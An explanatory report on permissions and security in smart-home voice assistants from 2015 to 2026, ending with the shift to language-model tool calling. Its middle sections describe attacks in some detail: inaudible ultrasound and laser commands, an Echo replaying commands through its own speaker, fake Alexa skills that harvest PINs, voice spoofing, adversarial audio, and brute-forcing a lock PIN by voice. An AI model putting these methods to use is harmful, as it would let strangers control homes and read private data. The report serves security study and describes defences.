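Google requires an extra check for any operation that could leave a device "non-secure or disabled", such as unlocking a door, turning off a camera or disabling an alarm. The user must enter a PIN or password, or confirm on a secured phone. Locking the door needs no check, because a mistake would usually be less serious. Google gave developers until 12 April 2021 to follow its updated rules (Perrigo, 2021, *Google sets some guidelines for Assistant-enabled smart devices*). It also forbids a few functions, including moving passenger vehicles and operating pool covers from inside the home.

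On a speaker, the check was usually a spoken PIN. The assistant asked for the PIN and opened the lock only if the answer matched. This works well against misheard requests and voices on television, which are unlikely to include the right number. It works less well against people nearby, because anyone who hears the owner say the PIN can repeat it.

Phones could use their lock screen instead. A locked phone's assistant would still set a timer, but it might not read out messages or open a door until the owner unlocked the phone with a code, fingerprint or face. Nobody could learn the code by listening, but the owner had to have the phone within reach.

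Once a user has set up the second check, Google lets device makers offer a way to turn it off if they clearly explain the consequences. Perrigo observed that a user who agrees to the warning takes over responsibility from the developer and Google. The warning may well be fair to the person who reads it, but other people in the house also lose the check's protection.

### Matter's access-control list

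In September 2022 the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter Specification* (2022) introduced a common standard for smart-home devices from different makers. Under Matter, each device, such as a lamp or lock, enforces its own access limits. It stores an access-control list, and its software checks every request against that list, including requests from other devices in the same house.

According to Matter's *Access Control Guide*, each entry in the list has four parts. They specify a privilege level, how a controller must prove its identity, which controllers the entry covers, and which parts of the device they may use. If no entry permits a request, the device refuses it. The guide and *ACL Cluster*, a file of definitions from the standard, describe four levels, each of which includes the ones above it in this table:

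| Privilege | What it adds |
|---|---|
| View | Reading the device's state, such as whether a lamp is on |
| Operate | Using the device's main function, such as switching the lamp |
| Manage | Changing lasting settings, such as which lamps a wall switch controls |
| Administer | Reading and changing the access-control list |

These are the usual requirements, and some functions need a higher level. Suppose that a household sets up a lamp and a lock with a phone app, and then adds a smart speaker as another controller with limited access. The lists might contain these entries:

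| List stored on | Controller | Privilege | Parts covered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Phone app | Administer | All | The app can do anything, including change the list |
| Lamp | Speaker | Operate | On/off | The speaker can switch the lamp but not dim it |
| Lock | Phone app | Administer | All | The app can do anything, including change the list |
| Lock | Speaker | View | All | The speaker can report whether the door is locked but cannot lock or unlock it |

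If someone tells this speaker to unlock the door, the lock rejects the command, even if the speaker maker's software has a serious bug. This limit is stronger than a setting in the speaker's app, which the same bug might bypass.

But if the family wants the speaker to lock the door at night, the speaker needs the Operate privilege on the lock, which also lets it unlock the door. An entry in Matter's access list can name a group of functions, called a cluster, but not a single command. *Add DiagnosticLog and Update zap file*, a change to one of Matter's example programs for locks, lists locking and unlocking together. On this point, Matter's list is as coarse as SmartThings' lock capability was in 2016. A lock can still require a PIN for remote commands, an option that Nordic Semiconductor's *Matter* guide describes for its example lock.

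The lists also depend on who set up the device. A reply in *studying Matter*, a discussion on Nordic's developer forum, explains that the controller that sets up a device has the Administer privilege by default. If the family had set up the lock with the speaker instead of the phone app, the speaker would have started with full control. The standard also requires a device to have room for only three entries for each group of devices under common management. One usually goes to the administrator, so a cheap device may have little room for detailed rules.

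### Reaching a window through a heater

An access-control list limits which commands a device accepts from each controller, but it can't limit how devices affect each other through heat, light and movement.

Suppose an assistant has permission to control a heater but not the motorised window in the same room. The family has also written an automation rule that opens the window when the room is hotter than 28 degrees. Someone tells the assistant to turn the heater up, and the heater accepts the command. The room warms to 29 degrees, and the automation service, which has permission to control the window, opens it. Every permission check worked correctly, but the assistant still caused a window to open that it was not allowed to control.

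*On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control* (Ding and Hu, 2018) describes how a burglar could use this chain to get into a house by taking control of only the heater. *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues, 2017) points out that the burglar may not need to take control of any device. If the fuse box is outside, using it to cut power to the air conditioning on a hot day could have the same effect.

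Surbatovich and colleagues also give an exact definition of when one rule can set off another. Rule A is linked to rule B if A's action is itself B's trigger, or if there is some physical medium *m*, such as temperature, sound or light, for which

changes(action of A, *m*) and monitors(trigger of B, *m*)

are both true. The same test can be used to work out what an assistant can reach indirectly. One starts with the devices it controls, adds every device that a linked rule would operate, and repeats this until there is nothing more to add. In the example, the assistant's direct reach is the heater, and its indirect reach includes the window. If another rule turned off the alarm when the window opened, the alarm would be within its reach too.

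Researchers have described many such chains. *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities* (2021) describes a robot vacuum that starts cleaning while the family is out. A motion sensor detects it, and a rule meant for people coming home unlocks the patio door. *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (2018) describes how turning on the television remotely can lead to a window opening, and calls the combination a "covert rule" because nobody wrote it. The problem continued after 2022. *SHACR* (2026) describes three rules that together left an apartment entrance unsecured, although none looked wrong on its own.

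Ding and Hu analysed 185 official SmartThings apps to estimate how many chains were possible. Their software extracted each app's triggers and actions from its code, and used the app's written description to identify the relevant physical conditions, such as temperature, motion or smoke. It then joined every action that could change a condition to every trigger that responded to it. It found 162 hidden chains, and the researchers classed 37 of them as highly risky.

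These were possible chains. A real house would have far fewer, because nobody installs all 185 apps and a heater can't trigger a sensor at the other end of the building. The risk classification measured how far a chain departed from the normal behaviour of official apps, which is only a rough guide to harm. In later work, Ding, Hu and Cheng tested running devices and identified 39 real physical interactions. The two counts come from different tests, so they can't show what share of possible chains are real.

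### How many automation rules were unsafe?

A rule can also be unsafe without being part of a chain. Surbatovich and colleagues examined 19,323 different rules that IFTTT users had published. They labeled each trigger and action by who could find out about it and who could cause it. A rule was potentially unsafe if it passed private information to a wider audience, for example by publishing every photo from a phone's front camera. It was also potentially unsafe if it let less trusted people control something that only the user should control, for example by turning a switch in the house on and off whenever anyone nearby posts a photo on Instagram.

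By this test, 9,637 rules, or 49.9%, were potentially unsafe. That figure includes rules whose safety depended on details the researchers could not see, such as whether an online folder was shared. Excluding those rules, the figure was 37%. The researchers also created imaginary users by sampling popular rules, and found that someone with 30 rules would typically have at least one that set off another.

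A later study by some of the same researchers suggests that the figure of one half greatly overstates the danger. In *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?* (2020), Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues collected 732 automated rules from 28 people and asked how they used them. The automatic test flagged about 57% of the rules, but when the researchers considered the context, they found that most of the flagged rules were harmless. Many saved information to a file that the user had not shared with anyone, or sent an e-mail to the user's own address. Only about 3% of all the rules could plausibly leak something harmful, and about 9% posed a serious risk of letting someone else control something.

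Even the 9% includes many rules that started an automation on another service, and the researchers could not see what those automations did. The 28 participants came from online home automation forums, and 27 were men. They may have been more careful than most users, or their homes may have been more elaborate and riskier. The researchers also assessed each rule separately, so the study does not show how often real users' rules formed dangerous chains.

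Some of the remaining risks were serious. Two participants had rules that mentioned turning on a waffle iron and "cat heaters", either of which could start a fire. Another had a rule that disarmed his outdoor security cameras when someone said "Disarm Blink" to Google Assistant. The researchers noted that a person outside the house might be able to say this loudly enough for the assistant to hear. The rule, as they describe it, had no PIN. Google's second check applies to commands that its assistant sends to a security system, but here the assistant would only have sent a phrase to IFTTT, which had its own permission to disarm the cameras.

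Cobb and colleagues also found a privacy problem the labels did not capture. Many rules recorded the movements of relatives, friends or neighbours, who might not have known about the rules. The owner had given every permission the software required, but the software had no way to ask the people being recorded.

### What the user still had to get right

By 2022 these controls could guarantee that certain commands would fail. A lighting company's server would reject a request outside the token's scope, and a Matter lock would reject a controller that was not on its list. Neither check depended on the assistant interpreting speech correctly, so a more capable assistant would also have been refused. The guarantee covered only direct commands, and it held only if the server or device had no exploitable faults.

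How much this protected a household depended on its own choices, such as which accounts it linked, whether it kept the PIN, and which automation rules it wrote. Google also lets users turn off "personal results" on each device, which stops the assistant from reading out personal information such as e-mails and calendar entries there. On shared speakers, this setting works together with Voice Match, which recognises the user's voice.

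Users made these choices one at a time, often months apart and in different companies' apps. A family might connect the heater to its assistant in January and write the rule for the window in June, when the heater was off. An ordinary approval screen would not have shown at either point that the assistant could now open the window. To warn the family, software would have needed access to all of the household's permissions and rules, including those held by competing companies.

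## Accidents and sound attacks, 2015 to 2022: the assistant obeys whoever it hears

When a request needed no PIN or unlocked phone, the assistants of this period obeyed anyone the microphone could pick up. They relied on walls and locked doors to keep everyone else out of range. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) attributes this reliance to the lack of any check on the speaker's identity. The first failures were accidents in which assistants obeyed voices from a nearby television.

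### Orders from the television

In January 2017 a morning programme in San Diego reported on a six-year-old in Dallas who had ordered a doll's house and a tin of cookies by talking to her family's Echo. The presenter, Jim Patton, said, "I love the little girl saying 'Alexa ordered me a dollhouse'." According to the BBC's *Amazon Echos activated by TV comment*, viewers then complained that their own Echos had responded by trying to order one. In 2014, an actor in an advertisement had switched on viewers' games consoles by saying "Xbox On".

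The San Diego incident depended on voice purchasing, which Amazon turned on by default. An Echo could place orders on the owner's Amazon account unless the owner had disabled the feature or set a confirmation code.

Snopes' *alexa orders dollhouse and cookies* (2017) found no confirmed case of a viewer receiving a doll's house because of the broadcast, although later accounts often said that many had. Amazon told Snopes that a purchase required a spoken "yes" after the request, and Snopes could not get either of its two test devices to buy anything without one. Snopes also could not reproduce the Dallas order. The permission to buy made the incident possible, but the confirmation question probably kept it from costing viewers any money.

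In April 2017 Burger King deliberately triggered Google Home speakers with a 15-second television advertisement. An actor in it said, "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?", and speakers in viewers' homes read out the start of the Wikipedia article on the Whopper. People soon edited the article, and one version listed cyanide among the ingredients.

This advertisement relied only on the default setting, which let any voice ask a general question. Because it asked only about a hamburger, it could not have reached a bank account or a door, and the worst result was an unwanted or false answer. Within hours, Google stopped its speakers from responding to the recording. Burger King then broadcast altered versions that worked again. Google had blocked only one clip, which is much easier than making the speakers ignore everyone who does not live in the house.

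### A private conversation in Portland

In May 2018 a woman in Portland, Oregon, told the Seattle television station KIRO that her family's Echo had recorded a conversation at home and sent it to one of her husband's employees. The employee had phoned to warn them and told them they had been talking about hardwood floors.

According to Amazon, the Echo made four mistakes in a row. It woke up at a word that sounded like "Alexa", then interpreted the talk that followed as a request to send a message. It asked aloud who the message was for, and matched something in the conversation to a name in the family's contacts. It then asked whether that name was right, and interpreted more of the conversation as "right". The woman said she had heard no such questions.

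The assistant could do this because it had permission to send voice messages and use the contact list. Without the contact list, the chain would have stopped at the third step. The confirmation question had helped with the doll's houses, but it failed here because the assistant took both the request and the answer from the same misheard conversation. A confirmation question is a weak check when the first error is likely to repeat.

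Amazon called the sequence unlikely, and it surely was for any one household. But Amazon had sold 100 million Alexa devices by early 2019. If each device had a one in ten million chance of such a sequence in a year, there would be about ten cases a year.

### Commands that people could not hear

In the accidents, people in the room could hear the television or the speaker's reply. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, tested whether someone could give an assistant commands that people couldn't hear. They converted spoken commands into ultrasound, which is too high-pitched for human hearing. A microphone's electronics slightly distort strong signals, and that distortion recreated the original speech inside the device. The device's filters then removed the ultrasound and left the command.

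The researchers tried this on 16 types of device running seven speech-recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now, Cortana and Alexa. It worked in some form on all of them. The range varied greatly:

| Device | Greatest distance at which it recognised a command |
|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | 175 cm |
| Amazon Echo | 165 cm |
| Samsung Galaxy S6 edge | 36 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | 18 cm |
| Audi Q3 car | 10 cm |
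| iPhone 6s | 4 cm |

They started a FaceTime video call on an iPhone, which would let the person at the other end see and hear the room. They also switched a phone to airplane mode and changed the destination in the Audi's navigation system. The Echo recognised "open the back door", but in the distance tests a command counted as successful if the device transcribed it correctly. Actually opening a door would also have required a connected lock.

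Short range was the main practical limit. Sugawara and colleagues report that a later team reached about 7.6 metres with an array of 61 loudspeakers, but louder ultrasound starts to produce sounds that people can hear. Researchers were still improving the method in 2025, when *SUAD* sent the ultrasound through solid material instead of air and activated assistants on six smartphones more than 89.8% of the time.

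### Laser light through a closed window

Sugawara and colleagues showed that an attacker could command a voice assistant from outside the room. They found that the microphones in phones and smart speakers respond to light as well as sound. When they varied a laser's brightness in the pattern of a recorded voice and pointed it at a microphone, the device processed the light as speech.

The researchers tested 17 popular products and could control every one. A test counted as a success only if the device recognised four different commands, each three times in a row. Most of the smart speakers met this standard at 50 metres, the full length of the corridor where the team could safely use a stronger laser. Two speakers, a Google Home and an Echo Plus, met it at 110 metres in a longer corridor, with a laser no more powerful than an ordinary pointer. Phones and tablets were less sensitive and responded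 at 5 to 20 metres. In a more realistic test, the researchers stood in a bell tower and gave commands to a Google Home in an office 75 metres away, through a closed double-glazed window.

The attack is unlikely in most homes because the attacker needs a clear view of the microphone and careful aim, and the owner may notice the device's lights or spoken reply. But it shows that a voice command can come from someone the household has not let in.

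The researchers' next steps depended on which devices the owner had connected. They opened a garage door, for which the assistant often required no extra check. A front-door lock made by August required a PIN but allowed unlimited wrong guesses. The researchers' program spoke one number after another until the door unlocked, which took at most about 36 hours for a four-digit PIN. Alexa's own PIN check stopped after three wrong attempts and sent the user to a phone app.

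With a Tesla linked to the assistant, they could find the car's location and unlock its doors and boot without a PIN, but they could not start it unless the key was nearby. They could open a Ford and start its engine, but the engine stopped as soon as they moved the gear selector out of "Park". Each car had a check, independent of the assistant, that prevented the most serious outcome, driving the car away.

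### A speaker that gives itself orders

*Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) showed that an Echo Dot also obeyed commands in audio played through its own loudspeaker. A visitor with half a minute alone in the room could connect a phone to the speaker by Bluetooth and later play commands through it from outside the house. A remote attacker could instead persuade the owner to open a malicious radio skill.

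The researchers tested the Bluetooth method on their own accounts:

| Action | Successful attempts | Did Alexa ask for confirmation? |
|---|---|---|
| Turning off lights | 14 of 15 | Sometimes |
| Calling a phone number chosen by the attacker | 11 of 15 | Yes |
| Buying something on Amazon | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| Changing a linked calendar | 8 of 9 | Sometimes |

One of the five purchases was of the wrong product. Where Alexa asked for confirmation, the attacker only had to play a recording of "yes". Asking for confirmation probably protected the San Diego viewers, but it did not stop an attacker who expected the question. Esposito and colleagues also say the method could unlock doors or turn up the heating, but lights were the only household devices they tested.

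They then took an Echo into three homes. In all three, they connected to it without anyone noticing and could give it commands from outside the building. People in the same room always heard the commands and people in a non-adjacent room never did, so a real attacker would have needed to time them carefully.

In another test, the researchers left their own skill running, which imitated Alexa. It intercepted all 41 requests that the residents made, fetched the real answers and read them out a few seconds late. The residents noticed the delay and blamed a bug. One restarted the device because of a blinking light, and the others kept using it. The skill could also have asked for a PIN, and the residents would have had little reason to refuse. Amazon rated the vulnerabilities as medium severity.

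### Skills that passed review

The imitation of Alexa depended on a skill, and Amazon and Google both reviewed skills (Google called them actions) before publishing them. Cheng, Wilson and colleagues tested that review in *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020). Over 15 months, they submitted skills that deliberately broke the companies' published rules, for example by collecting personal information from children. Amazon approved all 234 it received, and Google approved 148 of 381, or 39%.

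Google's review was clearly stricter, but a developer who could resubmit would not have needed many attempts to pass it. On Amazon's platform, even a perfect review would not have been enough, because a skill's program ran on the developer's own server. Esposito and colleagues point out that a developer could get a harmless version approved and then change it without another review.

These experiments show what reviewers would approve, not how many published skills were harmful. Large surveys of the stores suggest that open abuse was much less common. In *SkillExplorer* (2020), Guo and colleagues used software to hold conversations with about 30,800 skills. They found 1,141, or just under 4%, that asked for private information without following the platforms' rules, and 68 that kept listening after the user told them to stop.

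Lentzsch and colleagues examined more than 90,000 Alexa skills in *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (2021). Several skills could share a spoken name, so a user might open the wrong one. A developer could also publish under any company's name. The researchers found no sign that attackers were exploiting similar names on a large scale. But about 23% of the skills with permission to use sensitive data had privacy policies that did not fully disclose what the skills collected.

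Permissions were of limited help here because they controlled only what Amazon's servers would hand over. Amazon required a skill to have the user's approval before it could read a stored address or phone number, but a skill without that approval could still ask "What is your address?" and record the answer of a user who took its voice for Alexa's. Playing audio needed no special permission, and the user did not have to install anything first.

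### What the permissions did limit

In both the accidents and the laboratory attacks, what the household had connected to the assistant limited the damage. Esposito and colleagues could change a calendar only because someone had linked one, and Sugawara and colleagues could unlock a car only if its owner had connected it. Turning off voice purchasing would also have prevented purchases triggered by ultrasound, laser or television.

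But a smart speaker could expose more than its list of linked accounts suggests. It comes with a microphone and a voice that users trust. A malicious skill could use these to collect private information, and if calling was enabled, a stranger could listen to a room.

Within that limit, the permission checks did not establish who was asking. Alexa attached the same valid token to a command whether it came from the owner, a guest or a laser, which made it a confused deputy. In *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that when a newer assistant hears a command correctly, that does not establish where the command came from or whether the speaker has the authority to give it.

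Reducing the assistant's access was therefore a reliable remedy, but it also took useful functions away from the owner. If the assistant could not control the door lock, neither a burglar nor the owner could use it to unlock the door. To unlock the door only for the owner, the assistant needed some proof of identity.

### Why a voice is weak proof of identity

An assistant can check a speaker's voice against the recording it already has of its owner, but this doesn't keep everyone else out. The software accepts a new recording if it is similar enough to the stored samples. The threshold can't be very strict, because the owner sounds different with a cold, in a noisy room or at a different distance from the microphone, and a loose threshold lets in other people who sound similar.

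Zhang and colleagues measured how loosely Siri matched its user's voice on an iPhone 4s. They trained it on one synthetic voice, then played "Hey Siri" in 89 others, and 35 of them (39%) woke it. Sugawara and colleagues ran a similar test with a real woman's voice on an iPhone, a Google phone, a Samsung phone and an iPad. Each device accepted at least one of the 18 English voices from a free online service as hers.

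A rough calculation shows why a few voices are enough. If each unrelated voice had only a 10% chance of passing, and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one of 18 would pass is

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 0.85

or 85%. Someone with three guesses at a random four-digit PIN has a 0.03% chance.

Anyone who has recorded the owner's voice can also replay it to the assistant, and the owner cannot change it afterwards like a PIN. The phones made this easier because they checked the speaker's voice only on the wake word. In tests by Sugawara and colleagues, a phone trained on a woman's voice carried out commands in which she said the wake word and a man said the rest.

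Smart speakers used voice recognition even less. It was off by default and was mainly meant to give each family member the right calendar or playlist. The researchers found that Google Home and Alexa speakers refused purchases from a voice they did not recognise, but would unlock a door for the same voice, which is more dangerous. They guessed that the speakers checked the voice for purchases because a purchase needs an account to bill.

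Android had a feature that unlocked the whole phone when it recognised the owner saying "OK Google". Google warned in the settings that a similar voice or a recording might also work, and it withdrew the feature in 2018 and 2019. After that, a recognised voice could get some personal answers on a locked phone if the owner allowed it, but could no longer unlock the phone. Amazon did not use its voice training to restrict actions either. Esposito and colleagues attribute this to the known ways of deceiving systems that recognise voices.

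### Checking the sound instead of the speaker

Other researchers tried to detect whether a command came from a person. Ultrasound fades faster than audible sound, so microphones on different sides of a device receive it at noticeably different strengths. EarArray, a detector based on this effect, identified inaudible commands with 99% accuracy, according to *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023). The defence in *SUAD* instead plays its own inaudible signal to scramble the attacker's, and blocked more than 98% of attacks without disturbing normal speech. A device could similarly flag a command as suspicious when only one of its microphones picks it up, as happens with a laser.

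Another kind of attack hides a command in audible sound, such as a piece of music altered so slightly that people notice nothing but the speech-recognition model transcribes the command. The recording exploits one model's weights, the millions of numbers that determine how it processes sound. Many devices use identical models, so one recording may work on all of them. The method has since spread to language models that process audio directly. Futurism's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos Can* (2026) describes an attack that took half an hour to prepare but required a full copy of the target's weights.

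In 2026, Ying Meng and Qiang Zeng of George Mason University presented DivNet, a defence that gives each device a slightly different model. DivNet looks for weights that can be changed to disrupt attacks with little effect on the recognition of ordinary speech. It changes a selection of them to make a new version, which takes a few milliseconds and no retraining. A manufacturer could install different versions on different speakers and update each speaker's version from time to time.

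According to *Bot może usłyszeć polecenie, którego ty nie słyszysz. Konieczna nowa ochrona*, an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, the researchers tested DivNet on the speech-recognition systems Wav2Vec2 and DeepSpeech, using both digital files and recordings played aloud in a room. Attacks prepared for the original model succeeded far less often against the altered versions, which remained accurate on normal speech and took no longer to process it. In one demonstration, the original model transcribed a hidden command to unlock a door, and two altered versions did not.

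The number of possible versions, which exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe, is a poor measure of the protection because an attacker needs only one recording that works on enough versions. Meng and Zeng tested particular methods of altering audio, so a new method might work better.

DivNet is unlikely to help against DolphinAttack or Light Commands, because both deliver ordinary speech to the recogniser, and every version has to transcribe ordinary speech correctly. For the same reason, it would not have stopped the Burger King advertisement or a stranger shouting through a letterbox. No widely used product includes it yet, but Meng and Zeng are preparing patent applications and hope to interest large manufacturers.

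## Language models replace the fixed list, 2023 to 2026

The smart speakers in those attacks could carry out only requests that developers had defined as intents. Between 2023 and 2026, Amazon, Google and Apple replaced the classifiers that matched speech to intents with language models. A language model can interpret almost any sentence, but on its own it only produces text. To switch on a lamp, it needs a tool, which is a function that the surrounding software runs when the model outputs a call to it.

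### How tool calling works

The assistant's software first gives the model the user's request and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language, and the details it needs, such as a device and a temperature. Some products turn speech into text before this step, while others, as Wang and colleagues explain, feed an encoded form of the sound straight into the model.

The model then either answers in words or writes a structured call, such as set_temperature(bedroom, 20). Software outside the model runs the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model uses that result to decide whether to make another call or give a final reply. A model that repeats this loop to complete a task is working as an agent.

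*SMH-Bench* (2026), a test of language models in simulated homes, puts the same thing in two short formulas. A call is

a = d.s(p)

where *d* is a device, *s* is one of the services it offers, and *p* is the details. If H(t) is the state of the whole home before the call, the state afterwards is

H(t+1) = T(H(t), a)

where T is the software that runs the call. In the simulator, T first checks that the device offers the service and that the value is within range. If the check fails, nothing in the home changes.

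This check shows only that the call is valid. An enforcement layer can check at the same point whether the person speaking has permission to unlock the door.

### "It's too hot in here, and I have guests at seven"

A fixed-command assistant would score this sentence against each of its intents. The sentence names no device and no temperature, and only half of it is about the heat. The best matches might be a thermostat intent with an empty temperature slot, and a calendar intent with "guests" as the title and seven o'clock as the time. The assistant would act on only one of them, so it would either ask "What temperature?" and ignore the guests, or create the appointment and leave the temperature unchanged. A programmer could have added an intent for "it's too hot" that turned the heating down, but that would do little on a summer evening in a house with air conditioning.

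Now suppose that a language model has tools for listing devices, reading their state and changing it. Seo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SimuHome*, built a simulated home with tools of this sort. A run might go as follows, with invented results:

| Call the model writes | Result the software returns |
|---|---|
| get_room_devices(living_room) | Air conditioner, blind, two lamps |
| get_temperature(living_room) | 28 degrees |
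| set_temperature(air_conditioner, 22) | Error: the air conditioner is off |
| turn_on(air_conditioner) | Done |
| set_temperature(air_conditioner, 22) | Done |

The model might then reply that it is cooling the living room to 22 degrees and will leave the air conditioner on for the guests. No programmer wrote this sequence, and the model corrected its own mistake after an error message showed that it had left out a step. The older chain of classifiers had no way to correct a call after an error. In the simulated home, more than 40% of successful attempts at explicit device commands included an invalid call that the model then corrected.

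The model still had to infer much of what the user wanted. The user never mentioned 22 degrees and may have wanted the guests in the calendar after all. The word "here" is also a problem, because the model gets the room only from the software, which normally uses the location of the speaker that picked up the request. Android Planet's *De Google Assistent verdwijnt nu echt van je Google-speaker*, a Dutch article from November 2026, reports that the living-room speaker often answered a person standing in the kitchen. If that happened with this request, every call could be valid and still cool the wrong room.

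### Alexa+, Gemini for Home and Siri AI

Amazon began testing Alexa+ in February 2025 and opened it to all Prime subscribers in the United States on 4 February 2026. It runs on Amazon's Nova models and models from the AI company Anthropic, according to MacRumors' *Amazon's Alexa+ Now Free for All U.S. Prime Members*. It can order takeaway, reserve restaurant tables, book rides and arrange home repairs, as well as control household devices.

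Amazon organises these abilities into "experts". Engadget's *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* quotes Amazon's definition: "groups of systems, capabilities, APIs, and instructions" for particular types of task. (An API is an interface that one program offers to another.) Alexa+ can combine services in ways the old skills could not. Engadget's example is an evening out with concert tickets from Ticketmaster, a table through OpenTable, an Uber ride and a dessert from Grubhub. In October 2026, Alexa+ was fully available only in the United States and Canada, with early access in ten other countries.

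Google announced Gemini for Home in August 2025, according to Infobae's *Google Assistant desaparecerá de los altavoces de Google en 2027* (2026). In its launch post that October, Google (2025) conceded that its earlier products took simple commands and seldom understood the user's context. The new assistant was still in early access in November 2026. According to Google's release notes (2026), by late May it was available in 19 countries and ran on Gemini 3.1. In one sentence, a user could ask it to lower the blinds, dim the lights, set a timer and start a podcast. Since April, users have also been able to turn on a mode that keeps the microphone active for a few seconds after each answer, so that they and their guests can follow up without repeating the wake word.

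Google has scheduled the end of its old assistant, Google Assistant, for 4 September 2026 on Android phones and watches (ChannelNews, *Google's Latest Gemini for Home Update Is Frustrating Users*, 2026) and for 2 August 2027 on speakers and smart displays (Schenck, *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*, 2026). ID.nl's *Google vervangt Assistant door Gemini* adds that owners must accept the switch to Gemini themselves, and that their speakers will stop working until they do. They cannot switch back afterwards, so a household that preferred the fixed list will not be able to keep it on Google's speakers.

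Apple was the last to rebuild its assistant. It presented the new version, Siri AI, in June 2026 with the iOS 27 phone software, as CE Pro's *Apple Intelligence Brings Smarter Cameras, Home App Updates to Apple Ecosystem* reported. Apple released it in September. In May, the company had agreed to pay $250 million to settle a lawsuit over the delay.

Siri AI can search the messages, mail, notes, photos and calendars on the user's iPhone. Livingetc's *Siri's AI Found My Swedish Aunt's Marinade Recipe In a Years-Old Message* describes a request for a barbecue marinade that the writer's mother had sent her. Siri AI found a photograph of it in a message from 2023, translated the ingredients and put them in a note. It also copied dates from a school e-mail into the family calendar.

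Siri AI works with other companies' apps through actions that the apps declare to it. An earlier framework, SiriKit, limited apps to requests that Apple defined. With a later one, App Intents, developers define their own actions and describe what each one does and which details it needs. These descriptions serve the same purpose as the tool list above. In TechRadar's *'A really fun, hard-fought journey'*, an Apple executive said that Siri AI can now act across thousands of apps. In November Apple built a $299 smart display, HomeView, around Siri AI.

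### Failures of competence and failures of access

Reviewers and users have found many faults in all three products. A competence fault is one where the assistant had the tools and permissions it needed but still did the wrong thing. An access fault is one where a better model with the same tools and permissions would also have failed.

Commands reached the wrong devices mostly because assistants were not competent enough at choosing the right ones. In March 2026 Google changed Gemini for Home so that, for people with more than one home, "turn off all lights" would apply only to the home they were in. The same update restricted "turn off the kitchen" to lights. In both cases the assistant had been choosing the wrong targets from devices it had permission to control. An assistant with permission for only one home, though, could not have turned off the lights in another.

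In May Google made another fault less common. Gemini had been telling users that it could not do things it could, such as play music or control lights, although they had given it access. An assistant's own explanation of why it failed is therefore poor evidence of the real cause.

*Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes* (Keverenge, 2026) describes two repairs from late November. Gemini had sometimes lost track of which lights a user had just turned off when asked to turn them back on, and it had wrongly said that nothing was playing when asked to stop the music. Both look like failures of competence, though the music error could also have come from the software that reports what a speaker is playing.

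Inconsistency is harder to establish. ChannelNews reported in September that some people found alarms, automations and device controls less reliable with Gemini than with Google Assistant. Android Planet found simple tasks slower, and noted that different wordings could confuse Gemini, which had been less of a problem with the old programmed commands. The design is partly responsible. A fixed list sends the same transcribed words to the same routine each time, whereas a language model chooses the calls anew for each request and may choose differently. Engadget reported similar complaints about Alexa+, whose users had to double-check its work.

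Gemini is getting better at running smart homes, at least on Google's own hardware. Grush (2026), in *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home*, had problems at first but found that even old Google speakers improved dramatically after the November updates. Two of his problems were caused by the lack of a working connection rather than by the assistant's intelligence. A cheap smart plug stopped working after the switch, and a JBL display stayed on Google Assistant because Gemini was not yet available on it.

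Apple's faults were more mixed. In Tom's Guide's *Apple's Siri AI still lags behind Gemini and Alexa+ on Apple HomeView*, a tester ordered a pizza through Uber Eats with Alexa+, while Siri AI offered only to make a phone call. The article takes this as a sign that Siri isn't smart enough. But it also describes a test in which Siri AI on an iPhone was asked to find well-rated restaurants near a New York park with lunch for under $50, and to draft a message with each address and best dish. This "worked seamlessly". A model that can do that could probably fill in a pizza order, so it's more likely that Siri AI had no ordering action to call.

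The same article cites an Engadget finding that Siri AI on HomeView falls back on general knowledge when the owner's iPhone is out of range. This is also an access limit, because the personal data is on the phone. According to Engadget's *Apple HomeView review*, the display's usefulness depends on how much of that data the owner lets Siri use.

Other faults on HomeView were clearly problems of competence or ordinary software quality. The journalist Joanna Stern found that Siri could control individual devices but struggled with household tasks that took several steps. It also got stuck for minutes on a simple sum. The Verge's reviewer, quoted in IT之家's *苹果智能家庭中枢 HomeView 首批评测出炉*, found that requests involving personal information were often slow and sometimes failed.

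That reviewer also reported the opposite fault, in which the shared screen showed her the content of her daughter's text messages. A more capable model would not have prevented this.

### The front door that Siri would not open

Stern's best-known complaint is a good test of the distinction. She used HomeView at home for a week before its release on 13 November 2026. According to *Apple HomeView*, an article on the German site ifun.de, Siri controlled her lamps and thermostats by voice without trouble, but refused to unlock doors or open the garage even though the display had recognised her face. Tom's Guide cited the refusal to unlock the door as one piece of evidence that Siri lagged behind its rivals.

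The evidence suggests that Apple withheld access. Stern could unlock the door by tapping HomeView's screen, so the lock and its connection both worked. Siri could already operate other devices, and Apple confirmed that it had deliberately made Siri refuse, because an unauthorised person might give the command. Permission to unlock by voice was the only one of the five conditions for unlocking a door that was missing, so a much better language model would not have unlocked it either.

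It is reasonable to trust a recognised person to tap a button but not to speak, because someone who taps the screen has to be standing at it, which usually means inside the house. A voice can come from a television or through a letterbox while the owner happens to be in front of the camera, so recognising the owner's face does not show who spoke.

Apple also treats recognition on HomeView as weaker proof than Face ID, the system that unlocks an iPhone. According to Biometric Update's *Apple details HomeView biometric security as anti-spoofing safeguards emerge*, the display compares faces and voices with up to six household profiles. To show private messages, it also requires a paired, recently unlocked iPhone or iPad. Stern tried and failed to access another person's messages by imitating a voice and by wearing a disguise. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer over one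 week.

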